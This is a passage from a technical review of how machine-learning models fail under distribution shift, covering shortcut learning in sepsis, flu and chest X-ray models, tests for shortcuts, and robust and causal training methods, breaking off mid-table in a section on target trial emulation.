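The most direct test is to run the model on cases from a place that contributed no training data. Developers often skip this test. *A Literature Review on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* covers 23 studies that diagnosed covid-19 from chest images. Seven tested their models on an independent dataset, including only one of the 11 that used X-rays.

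Hundreds of hospitals already had Epic's sepsis model when outside researchers published a large test of it. Epic is a large US supplier of hospital record software, and the model was meant to give staff early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

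In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert threshold the researchers chose, the model flagged 843 of these and missed the rest. It flagged 6,971 stays in total, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The alerts identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not promptly given antibiotics.

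Epic objected that the study left out the tuning a hospital does before using the model. The two sets of figures also use different definitions of sepsis, so a shortcut may not explain the whole gap. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) gives stronger evidence of a shortcut. With predictions from the whole hospital stay, the Epic model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. This fell to 62% with only the predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Doctors order blood cultures when they suspect a serious infection, so the model seems to have relied heavily on their suspicion, as the models based on the timing of blood tests did. A model that does this is of little use for warning a doctor who doesn't yet suspect sepsis.

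In 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported from company documents that Epic was overhauling the model. Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Reducing the reliance on antibiotic orders directly addresses the apparent shortcut. Local training mainly helps with differences between hospitals, and a model trained on local data could still learn to rely on doctors' orders.

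A model can also fail over time in the place it was built for. Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) describes how Google screened 50 million common searches and kept the 45 that together tracked official figures best. On data from the 2007–08 season, which Google had not used to build the model, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures across nine regions.

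The model then underestimated the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived outside the usual season, and Google revised it. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. During the 2012–13 season, they reached more than double the official figure. One likely cause was how Google chose the search terms. It had 50 million candidates and only 1,152 data points, so many searches could match the flu curve just because they were popular in winter. The developers had already had to remove some about high-school basketball. Google was also changing its search engine to suggest related terms, which may have led people to search for flu more often.

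The held-out season could not reveal these problems because it resembled the seasons in the training data. A comparison with a simple forecast would have been more informative. Lazer and colleagues projected current flu levels from official reports that were a few weeks old, with an average error of 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Google's estimates. Combining the two sources reduced the error to 0.232, so the search data contained useful information. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

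### The group with the worst accuracy

Testers can detect a shortcut using only data from the original site if they group the cases by whether the shortcut agrees with the correct label. In the X-ray example, the marker agrees with the diagnosis for 9,500 patients and disagrees with it for 500. A model that follows the marker is right for all of the first group and none of the second, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. A model that follows the real sign would score 85% in both groups.

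However, someone first has to suspect that the model relies on the marker and record which images contain it. The test set also needs enough counterexamples, which are rare because the shortcut works well on data from the same source as the training data. A test set of 200 patients would contain only about ten.

Developers make the problem worse when they use the same few counterexamples to choose between models. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for correcting shortcuts and chose each method's settings by its accuracy averaged over groups in a validation set. Validation scores were well above test scores. On one set of celebrity photographs, where the task concerned blond hair, the setting with the best validation score did worse on the test data than another the study had tried. The paper suggests that the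 smallest groups may have caused the discrepancy, since a group with two images can easily be classified correctly by luck. A model that guesses at random between two answers has a one in four chance of getting both images right. If 20 such models guess independently, the probability that at least one does so is more than 99%.

### Changing the input

A tester can get stronger evidence about a suspected shortcut by changing only that feature of the input and checking whether the prediction changes. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) used this approach on models that diagnose covid-19 from chest X-rays.

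Many early models of this kind learned from two separate sources, one for patients with covid-19 and one for everyone else, so a model could predict the disease perfectly by telling the sources apart. DeGrave and colleagues recreated this setup with 408 positive images, collected from scientific articles and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital. They also assembled a seemingly fairer dataset from one region of Spain, with 1,596 positive images from a group of hospitals and 96,270 negative ones from a single hospital in Valencia. They trained neural networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

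All the models did almost perfectly on new images from their own dataset and much worse on images from the other. DeGrave and colleagues report that the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 for models trained on one dataset and from 0.992 to 0.76 for models trained on the other. The gap remained with simpler models. It also remained when Spanish images counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of covid-19, so differences in the labels are unlikely to explain the drop.

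To find out what the models were using, the researchers swapped the text markers that show the left or right side of the body between a positive and a negative image. For the negative image, the predicted log odds of covid-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive image, they fell from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of almost 99%. Swapping the markers had a significantly larger effect than swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size, which served as a control. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the predicted odds.

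These figures show that a feature with no medical meaning could change a prediction drastically, but they come from individual images, so they don't measure how often markers determined the result. The probability for the positive image was still 98.7%, which suggests that the model was also using other features, though these weren't necessarily signs of disease.

The study also found that testing at new hospitals can miss some shortcuts. Neural networks could identify a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, in both datasets. If either is linked to covid-19 at both sites, a model can use it and still do well on the external test. The researchers concluded that real signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance, but they inferred this without isolating each feature's contribution.

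The practical harm was probably small. According to Imaging Technology News, several hospitals had installed at least one such model, COVID-Net, but nobody had established whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, since doctors usually diagnosed covid-19 with a laboratory test.

### Explanation maps

An explanation map colours each part of an image by how much it supposedly contributed to the prediction. Most methods calculate this from the model's internal weights or from how much its output changes when each pixel changes. The maps are popular for finding shortcuts because the tester doesn't have to suspect a particular shortcut in advance. In a well-known 2019 case, a map highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and the watermark was found to be more common on those pictures than on pictures of cars.

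In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether such maps identify what a model has learned. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 4,800 pictures of each, under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on part of the image in 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it helped to tell them apart. In the second, it appeared on half the pictures of each animal and had no predictive value. In the third, no training picture had a watermark.

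The models trained under the first condition used the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on pictures similar to those they were trained on, but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Models trained under the second condition scored about 0.89 on both tests.

The maps barely distinguished between these models. When a test picture contained a watermark, all five methods typically gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, regardless of the model's training condition. Across all three conditions, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's measured importance, while whether the watermark had been a useful or irrelevant clue during training explained only 2% to 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no trained model.

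In a further experiment, the researchers reversed the brightness scale so that darker pixels had higher values. The images contained the same information, and the models were about as accurate as before. But two of the five methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark, and a third did so under two of the three conditions. The maps from these methods were apparently affected by the size of the pixel values.

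Models that had never seen a watermark in training had an AUC of 0.87 or 0.85 on watermarked pictures, instead of 0.90, so the watermark did affect their predictions. This makes it less damaging than it looks that the maps gave the watermark the most importance for these models. The comparison between the useful and the irrelevant watermark is more troubling, because a tester needs to tell those two cases apart. The experiments covered a few map methods on ordinary photographs, and other methods may do better.

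Maps also cannot point to shortcuts that are properties of the whole image. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) found that the contrast and sharpness of a chest X-ray can serve as such shortcuts for covid-19, because they depend on the equipment and its settings.

DeGrave and colleagues had also used maps, which highlighted the text markers and the shoulders. Clark and colleagues' results weaken the evidence from the maps but not from the swapping experiments. A map that highlights nothing suspicious is poor evidence that a model has no shortcuts. Maps can still suggest possible shortcuts, but a tester should then change the highlighted feature and measure the effect.

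### Does a better score at home mean a better score elsewhere?

Each of these tests takes work, and developers would need them less if the most accurate model in the training setting were also the most accurate elsewhere. In 2021, *Accuracy on the Line*, by Miller, Taori and colleagues, provided good evidence for this. The paper compared many models on pairs of datasets, one from the training setting and one from a different setting. When plotted on a scale stretched near 0% and 100%, the two accuracies usually lay close to a rising straight line. Models lost accuracy in the new setting but mostly kept their ranking. The paper also reported exceptions, including a dataset of tissue slides from different hospitals.

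The pattern doesn't imply that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice, though many people read it that way. The X-ray example shows why. Suppose several models differ only in how often they follow the marker when it disagrees with the real sign. A model that follows the marker in a fraction k of those cases scores 85 + 10k percent at the first hospital and 85 − 35k percent at the second. Each percentage point gained at the first hospital comes with a loss of 3.5 points at the second, so the line relating the two scores slopes down. If the models differ instead in how well they detect the real sign, both scores rise together. The slope depends on which of these differences is larger among the models compared, and on whether the shortcut changes between the two settings.

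*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that in most of the standard test datasets, the shortcut does not change in a way that hurts the models. A rising line on those datasets is therefore weak evidence about whether a model relies on shortcuts. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) also reported exceptions to the rising line among a wider range of models.

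#### When noise reverses the line

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified a combination of conditions that can make the correlation between accuracy in the training setting and accuracy in a new setting negative. In their first experiment, networks learned to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five. The researchers coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label, made some labels wrong, and trained the networks until they fitted every training example, including the mislabelled ones. They then tested the networks on correctly labelled digits whose colour was less informative. Networks that did better in the training setting also did better on this test when few labels had been made wrong, but did worse on it when more had.

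The second experiment used satellite images and more than 400 models. The researchers artificially linked geographic region to the type of object in the image, and added label noise with a probability of 0.5. Among models that had memorised all the noisy labels, higher accuracy in the training setting went with lower accuracy on the original test images, which did not have the artificial link. This negative correlation required both the shortcut and the memorised noise. Without label noise, the correlation was positive even with the shortcut. It was also positive, though weaker, when models trained on noisy labels did not fully memorise them because training stopped early, the network was narrow, or stronger penalties kept its weights small.

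The proposed explanation is that real features cannot account for a wrong label, so a model that must reproduce it has to use irrelevant ones. Each of these does little harm in the training setting, but a shift that moves many of them together can overturn the prediction. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose the classifier uses k irrelevant features, with weights between τ and M in size, and the new setting shifts them against the classifier by a weighted average of at least γ, with independent random variation of scale σ. If C is the highest score the classifier gives to any positive case, and C is less than kτγ, the shift turns a positive prediction negative with probability at least

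1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

When the other quantities stay fixed, Γ grows with k, so the error becomes more likely as the classifier uses more irrelevant features.

A larger dataset may not help, because it contains more wrong labels to memorise. In a linear simulation with one real feature and 299 irrelevant ones, more data always raised accuracy in the training setting. In the new setting, it raised accuracy when the labels were correct but lowered it when some were wrong. The satellite experiment did not test this effect, and its noise was far heavier than in most carefully kept records. The practical case for checking labels before collecting more data is still strong, since a developer who looked only at accuracy in the training setting would see steady improvement while the model got worse elsewhere.

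#### When an average hides the failure

Even when models that are more accurate in their training setting are also more accurate overall in a new setting, they can be less accurate on a subset of the new cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each of several datasets and recorded which models classified each case from the new setting correctly. They then searched for a subset of those cases on which the models with the best accuracy in the training setting did worst. They used some models for the search and checked the result on others.

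The researchers trained models on chest X-rays from four collections to detect whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Over all the test images, the correlation between the models' accuracy on the first four collections and their accuracy on the fifth was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 test images, or 77%, it was −0.60, so the positive trend depended on the other 16,433. Such subsets made up about half of a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, but only 6% of a set of drawings and photographs.

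One concern is that a search through so many images will always find some subset with the desired pattern. Salaudeen and colleagues partly address this by showing that the pattern held for models not used in the search, even those from different architecture families. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost none, so difficult images alone do not explain the negative trend. However, the new models were tested on the same images, so the results do not establish that the pattern would hold for new patients. The negative correlation alone also does not prove that a shortcut caused it.

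The finding is also easy to overstate. In *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as warning that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. A correlation of −0.60 means that models that did better on the original data tended to do worse on the subset, but there could be many exceptions. The correlation also doesn't measure how large the differences in accuracy were.

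A hospital choosing a model would need to know which patients are in the subset, but this is hard to find out. In the X-ray records, the subset differed from the full set in sex, race, the presence of medical devices and one category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs. That category was recorded for 68% of the subset and 61% of all the images, a difference too small to identify which patients are in the subset. A hospital could still use these attributes to group its own records and then compare the candidate models on the group where each does worst.

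## Training predictors that hold up in new settings

A developer who finds or suspects a shortcut can change the training data, the training objective, or the features the model may use. Each change helps under some distribution shifts and hurts under others, so the choice depends on what the developer knows about how the new setting will differ.

### Changing the data or the weight of each group

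Ordinary training on cases pooled from several settings, such as hospitals or years, minimises

Σₑ (nₑ/n) Lₑ(f)

where Lₑ(f) is the average loss of model f in setting e, which supplies nₑ of the n cases. Collecting more varied data changes the weights in this sum. It requires no knowledge of the shortcut and no causal graph, but a small addition may achieve nothing. In the X-ray example, the marker remained the better predictor until the second hospital supplied 22% of the training cases.

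Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues applied to neural networks, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

min_f max_g E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | G = g]

A group usually combines an outcome with a value of the shortcut, such as "ill patients without the marker". In the X-ray example, group DRO leads to a model that uses the real sign, because a model that follows the marker is always wrong in the groups where the marker misleads. Using the sign instead of the marker lowers accuracy by ten percentage points at the first hospital and raises it by 35 at the second. The usual algorithm trains on all the groups at once and gives more weight to those with high past losses.

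The developer has to know the group of every training case. A large network can also memorise the few training cases in a small group, so their training loss is low but new members of the group still get wrong predictions.

Polina Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a cheaper repair, which retrains only the last layer of a network. They assume that a network trained on flawed data still detects the real features, and that its last layer merely gives the shortcut too much weight. The developer keeps the earlier layers h fixed and refits the final weights w on a set B with equally many cases from each group:

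min_w Σ_{(x,y) in B} ℓ(wᵀh(x), y)

In a balanced set, the X-ray marker is unrelated to the diagnosis. If h encodes both features, the marker's log-odds weight falls from 2.94 to 0, while the real sign keeps its weight of 1.73. Only the cases in B need group labels, but the smallest group limits the size of B. With 10,000 patients, each group in which the marker is wrong has about 250 patients, so B can include about 1,000. With 200 patients, B can include only about 20.

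### Requiring the same relation in every setting

Other methods look for relations that stay the same across records from several settings, so the developer doesn't have to name the shortcut. They assume that an outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way in every setting, while other associations may change.

Invariant causal prediction, introduced by Jonas Peters and colleagues in 2016, tests each set S of features for the condition

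Y ⟂ E | X_S

This means that once the features in S are known, the setting E gives no further information about the outcome Y. The method keeps only the features that belong to every set that passes. If the settings don't act on the outcome directly and no hidden confounder interferes, the features it keeps are direct causes with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It can miss some causes or return nothing. The developer needs to know which setting each case came from, but doesn't need a causal graph. A developer who has a trustworthy graph can read the direct causes from it without running the tests.

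Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), from Martin Arjovsky and colleagues in 2019, extends the idea to inputs such as images, in which no single pixel is a cause. It learns a representation Φ of the input, together with a final predictor w that is the best one for that representation in every setting:

min_{Φ,w} Σₑ Lₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w ∈ argmin_v Lₑ(v∘Φ) for every e

This problem is hard to solve, so practical versions add a penalty when a small change to w would lower the loss in any one setting. A related method, risk extrapolation (REx), penalises differences in loss between settings. Both methods need training settings across which the shortcut's relation to the outcome changes.

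Anchor regression, from Dominik Rothenhäusler and colleagues, is a linear method that aims at limited shifts. It uses a recorded "anchor" A, such as the hospital or year, which shifts the other variables. Let r = Y − bᵀX be the prediction error, and let r_A be the part of it that a linear regression on A can predict. Anchor regression chooses the weights b by

min_b E[(r − r_A)²] + γ E[r_A²]

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares, and a larger γ puts more weight on errors that vary with the anchor. Under the method's linear model, the solution minimizes the worst-case error over shifts in the same directions as those the anchor produced in training and up to √γ times as large. The developer doesn't need a causal graph, but has to judge how large future shifts could be.

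### When causes predict better than all the features

A small example shows what a developer gives up by using only causes. Let X₁ cause Y, and let Y cause X₂:

Y = X₁ + N₁, X₂ = Y + N₂

N₁ and N₂ are independent noise terms with mean 0 and variances 1 and 0.25. X₁ might be a patient's exposure to a toxin, Y the severity of the resulting disease, and X₂ a blood test result that reflects the severity.

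X₁ estimates Y with variance 1, and X₂ measures it with variance 0.25. The best prediction weights them by the inverse of these variances, 1 and 4, which gives 0.2 X₁ + 0.8 X₂. Its error is

Y − (0.2 X₁ + 0.8 X₂) = 0.2 N₁ − 0.8 N₂

and the mean squared error is 0.04 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.2. The causal predictor, X₁ alone, has an error of 1, five times as large.

Suppose a new hospital uses a less precise blood test that raises the variance of N₂ to s. The combined predictor's error becomes 0.04 + 0.64 s, while the causal predictor's error stays at 1. The causal predictor has the lower error only if s exceeds 1.5, which is six times the old variance.

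A developer who expected s to stay at or below 1.5 could do better than either by using the predictor 0.6 X₁ + 0.4 X₂. Its error is 0.36 + 0.16 s, and it has the smallest possible worst-case error over that range.

| Predictor | Error at s = 0.25 | Error at s = 1.5 | Error at s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 X₁ + 0.8 X₂ | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 X₁ + 0.4 X₂ | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| X₁ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

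Anchor regression makes the same kind of compromise for shifts in averages.

If s has no limit, any predictor that gives X₂ a weight other than zero has an unlimited worst-case error, and X₁ alone is the safest choice. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, state the general result. Let f_causal predict Y from its direct causes, and let 𝒬 contain every distribution that someone could produce by setting the features to arbitrary values while leaving the mechanism behind Y alone. If the new setting belongs to 𝒬, then

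E_new[ℓ(Y, f_causal(X))] ≤ min_θ sup_{Q∈𝒬} E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_θ(X))]

The causal predictor's error in the new setting is no larger than the smallest worst-case error that any predictor can achieve across the shifts in 𝒬. Because this guarantee concerns the worst case, another predictor may do much better under the shift that actually occurs. The guarantee holds only if the data include all the direct causes of Y and the mechanism behind Y stays the same.

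When these last two conditions fail, the causal predictor can be more fragile than the combined predictor. Suppose an unrecorded cause raises Y by h on average in the new setting. The causal predictor misses the whole change, so its error becomes 1 + h². The combined predictor's error becomes 0.2 + 0.04 h², because the blood test responds to the disease whatever its cause. At h = 2, the errors are 5 and 0.36.

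In the same example, searching for invariance can also discard useful information. If the blood test works identically in every setting, both {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} pass the test of invariant causal prediction. The method keeps only X₁, the feature they share, which raises the error from 0.2 to 1. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a disease model that uses only causes ignores a symptom whose relation to the disease has not shifted. If X₁ also has the same distribution in every setting, so does Y. The empty set then passes too, and the method returns no features.

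### Sixteen tasks with real data

Nastl and Hardt tested whether causal features help in practice, using 16 prediction tasks covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained models on data from some settings, called domains, and tested them on others. In the diabetes task, for example, the domains are groups of people who report different races.

They used published research, government sources and a medical practitioner's advice to classify the features:

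- A feature is causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- The arguably causal set adds features that may also be affected by the outcome, and features whose effect on it is plausible but uncertain.
- A feature is anti-causal if the outcome almost certainly affects it, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.

For diabetes, the four causal features were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity was only arguably causal, since insulin treatment can increase weight. High blood pressure and heart disease counted as anti-causal, because diabetes raises the risk of both.

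For each set of features, the researchers tuned several kinds of model, including boosted decision trees and neural networks, and chose among them by accuracy in the training domains. The main results came from about 42,000 trained models.

In all 16 tasks, models using every feature had the highest accuracy in both the training domains and the new ones, within statistical error. Models using the arguably causal features came next, and those using only the strictly causal features came last. Causal features did not reduce the loss of accuracy between domains either. The loss was significantly smaller with all the features in seven tasks. It was clearly smaller with causal features only for hospital mortality, where the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

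The most surprising result was that adding anti-causal features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in the new domains in all five tasks that had them. On their own, the anti-causal features predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domains. The blood test in the small example shows one way such features can help, although the study doesn't establish that missing causes were the reason.

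Eight tasks had enough training domains for methods designed to find invariant relations. None of the five methods tested, which included IRM and REx, did better than ordinary models that used the arguably causal features.

Algorithms for discovering causes from data usually found none. Invariant causal prediction identified at least one cause in only one of six tasks, and two other algorithms did so in four of 14 tasks and one of 14. One of them identified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, but the researchers reasonably regard it as a consequence.

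The results did not depend on how the researchers had classified any single feature. They removed causal features one at a time, added features to the arguably causal set one at a time, and tried 500 random subsets of features per task. The only exceptions came from the task of predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, where some models did better in new domains without the feature recording which skill the question tested. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the result, so the exceptions don't favour causal features.

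### What the result leaves open

Nastl and Hardt say that their findings do not contradict the theory, but that real data of this kind are unlikely to meet its assumptions. One could object that their causal sets left out many real causes. The researchers classed only five of the 7,491 features in the hospital mortality data as causal. In seven of the 16 tasks, models with only causal features often did little more than predict the more common outcome. A model that lacks most of the causes has no worst-case guarantee, so its failure is not evidence against the theorem.

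A developer faces the same missing causes and the same uncertainty about which features are causal, so the objection gives them little reason to expect better results from causal features. The broader, arguably causal sets were meant to include every cause in the data, yet models trained on them never clearly outperformed models trained on all the features. The study is therefore good evidence against dropping non-causal features by default, though it doesn't test a complete list of causes.

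The shifts may also have been too mild. In their own simulations, Nastl and Hardt found, as Rothenhäusler and colleagues had, that causal features predict best only after a strong shift. Many real shifts may only change how often each combination of features occurs. If the chance of the outcome for a given combination stays the same, the best predictor using all the features is the same in every domain, and a flexible model with plenty of data can come close to it.

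Even a causal relation can differ between places. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. A predictor trained in Tennessee on class size alone would have overestimated the effect in California.

The researchers suggest that causal methods might help to predict hospital deaths after a change in the hospital's record system, and to predict pneumonia deaths outside hospital. But removing non-causal features would not solve the pneumonia problem, because asthma does affect survival, partly through the treatment it leads to. A causal model of the recorded outcome could therefore keep the asthma rule.

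### New claims about census data

In 2026, Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues reported in *CAFE* large gains from using causal information on US census data. Their system learns a causal graph and sorts the features into direct causes, indirect causes and others. It then uses reinforcement learning to construct new features, such as products and ratios of existing ones, favoring those built from likely causes.

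The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which balances the share of flagged cases that are correct against the share of true cases found. In the employment task, models trained on Californian data and tested on Texan data scored 0.665 with the original features and 0.765 with CAFE's. In the income task, CAFE's features raised the score from 0.688 to 0.737 for a model trained on Californian data and tested on Ohio data, and from 0.597 to 0.721 for one trained on 2014 data and tested on 2018 data.

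The results do not overturn those of Nastl and Hardt. CAFE uses the graph only as a guide and can still build features from variables that the graph treats as non-causal. Malarkkan and colleagues never compare causal features alone with all the features. Their main prediction model used default settings, whereas Nastl and Hardt tuned theirs. A well-tuned model might have gained much of the same accuracy from the original features. The census results also have no error bars.

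The census comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the causal graph. In separate tests, grouping features by the graph improved scores by 5–12% over random grouping, compared with 2–6% for grouping by correlation. This suggests that the graph contributed something beyond correlation, though not necessarily on data from a new state or year. In simulations, CAFE's advantage over a non-causal competitor fell from 4.3% when the researchers removed one true cause from the data to 1.2% when they removed three. The advantage disappeared when they made large changes to the mechanism behind the outcome. Both results fit the limits of the worst-case guarantee.

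Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, make a similar claim for a method that selects existing features. Their objective is

mean loss across settings + λ × variance of the loss across settings

so a larger λ favours features that predict about equally well everywhere. The method beat seven others on all 12 datasets, which did not include census data. But the researchers constructed the shifts themselves and allowed every method the same limited number of features. Their main comparison has no model that uses all the features, so it doesn't address the question that Nastl and Hardt asked. The method also remained competitive without its causal component, which suggests that much of its success came from elsewhere.

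### Repairing image models

Earlier research on images had reached a similar result. In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a set of image datasets and a common procedure for testing methods that aim to work in new settings. When they compared methods under the same conditions, none, including IRM and REx, systematically beat ordinary training. Later work argued that the shortcuts in most of the standard datasets do not change in a way that harms ordinary models. If so, those datasets are a poor test of such methods.

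*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* instead tests five methods for repairing models with a known shortcut. Papers that introduce such methods typically compare them with only a few others, and datasets and training procedures vary from paper to paper, so the reported gains often depend on the set-up. Group DRO and last-layer retraining come from work on robust training, while the other three come from research on explaining what a model has learned, and the two communities rarely cite each other.

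Two of the explanation-based methods look for the direction v in the network's internal features that corresponds to the shortcut. One of them removes that component, replacing the features h with

h − v vᵀ(h − z)

where z is the average for cases without the shortcut and v has length 1. This also removes useful information if the real features point partly in the same direction. The other method continues training with a penalty on how strongly the prediction responds to changes along v.

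The remaining method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, creates the missing counterexamples. A generator alters a training image just enough to change the model's answer, and a teacher labels the new image. Suppose removing the marker from an X-ray changes the model's answer from "ill" to "healthy", while a radiologist still sees disease. The altered image joins the training set with the label "ill", and the model trains again. In experiments, an unbiased model can serve as the teacher.

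The study deliberately made the task hard by using few training images and a shortcut that almost always matched the label in both the training and validation images. It ran the methods that need group labels once with the true labels and once with labels from an automatic tool that clusters explanation maps. The explanation-based methods generally did better than the other two, and counterfactual knowledge distillation improved the models most consistently. The automatic tool struggled in the cases where a developer would need it most, when features were complex or groups were very uneven.

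The ranking deserves some caution. Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, helped to develop the winning method. That method also benefits from a teacher who can recognise the correct answer in an altered image, information the other methods lack. The researchers applied group DRO to a model that had already learned the shortcut, although developers normally use it from the start. They tested only images and did not test IRM. The study still makes a good case that when counterexamples are nearly absent, creating new ones can work better than reweighting the few that exist.

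### Choosing the wrong invariance

Some methods require the model's internal features to have the same distribution in every setting. This causes errors when the outcome is more common in one setting than another. Suppose 10% of patients are ill at one hospital and 50% at another. If the internal features have the same distribution at both hospitals, any rule based on them flags the same share of patients at each. The error rates at the two hospitals then add up to at least 40 percentage points, whatever that share is. In *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) warn of this danger for systems that detect objects in images.

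The right condition depends on how the data arose. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, distinguish three conditions on a representation φ(X):

- φ(X) ⟂ E | Y suits features that the outcome causes, such as symptoms. Among patients with the same disease, the representation should look alike in every setting.
- Y ⟂ E | φ(X) suits features that cause the outcome, and it is the condition behind invariant causal prediction.
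- φ(X) ⟂ E suits a structure in which a hidden variable influences both the outcome and some of the features.

Imposing the wrong condition can make a model discard information it needs. Behnam and Wang therefore use the training data to give more weight to whichever condition a predictive model can come closest to satisfying. They report the best accuracy so far on three DomainBed datasets. The method needs training settings that differ enough to tell the three structures apart, and it assumes that one of these structures is correct.

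### Choosing by what is known about the shift

When a developer knows little about how a new setting will differ from the training data, the evidence favours a well-tuned model that is trained on data from varied settings and uses all the features available at prediction time. Knowing more about the difference can justify another method.

| What the developer knows | Reasonable choice | What it requires |
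|---|---|---|
| The mix of cases will change, but cases with the same features will have the same risk | Ordinary training on all the features | Enough cases of every kind expected in the new setting |
| A known shortcut will become unreliable, and counterexamples exist | Group DRO or last-layer retraining | Group labels, and enough counterexamples for both training and validation |
| A known shortcut will become unreliable, and counterexamples are almost absent | Collect or create counterexamples, or remove the shortcut from the input | An expert who can label altered cases, or a shortcut that is easy to separate |
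| Averages will shift in familiar directions by a limited amount | Anchor regression | A recorded anchor, a roughly linear relation and a limit on the shift |
| Effects of the outcome may change without limit | A model that uses only causes | Nearly all the direct causes, and a stable mechanism behind the outcome |
| The relation between the causes and the outcome will change | New data from the new setting | Outcomes recorded there |
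| The decision will change the treatment people receive | An estimate of the treatment's effect | Data or assumptions about what happens under each action |

A developer with data from several settings can compare candidate models by holding out one whole setting at a time, tuning each model on the rest and measuring its error on the setting left out. The candidates should always include an ordinary model that uses all the features. This check covers only shifts that resemble the differences between the recorded settings. If the data come from hospitals that all use the same blood test, for example, the developer can't tell from this check how the models will perform when one hospital replaces that test.

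## Estimating what an action does from past records

When a decision will change the treatment people receive, the developer has to estimate the treatment's effect. To do this from past records, researchers describe the trial they would have liked to run, draw a causal graph, check whether the records are enough to determine the effect, estimate it, and test how easily a hidden confounder could change the result.

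An invented example illustrates these steps. A hospital is deciding whether to give a drug to every patient admitted with a certain infection. It has the records of 1,000 such patients, 400 of whom doctors classed as severely ill on arrival.

| | Given the drug | Died | Not given the drug | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 300 | 90 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mildly ill | 100 | 5 (5%) | 500 | 50 (10%) |
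| All | 400 | 95 (23.75%) | 600 | 90 (15%) |

In both severity groups, patients who got the drug died less often. The drug looks harmful only in the bottom row, where the death rate is 23.75% with it and 15% without it. Severity is a confounder here, as it was in the intensive care example.

### Describing the trial first

In target trial emulation, researchers write the protocol of the randomised trial that would answer their question, and then imitate each part of it with the records. Miguel Hernán and James Robins set out this procedure in 2016. With the components listed in *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research*, the hospital's protocol might look like this:

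| Component | In the trial | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults admitted with the infection who are not already taking the drug | The same, using only what doctors knew on arrival |
| Treatment strategies | The drug on the day of admission, or no drug | Prescriptions dated that day |
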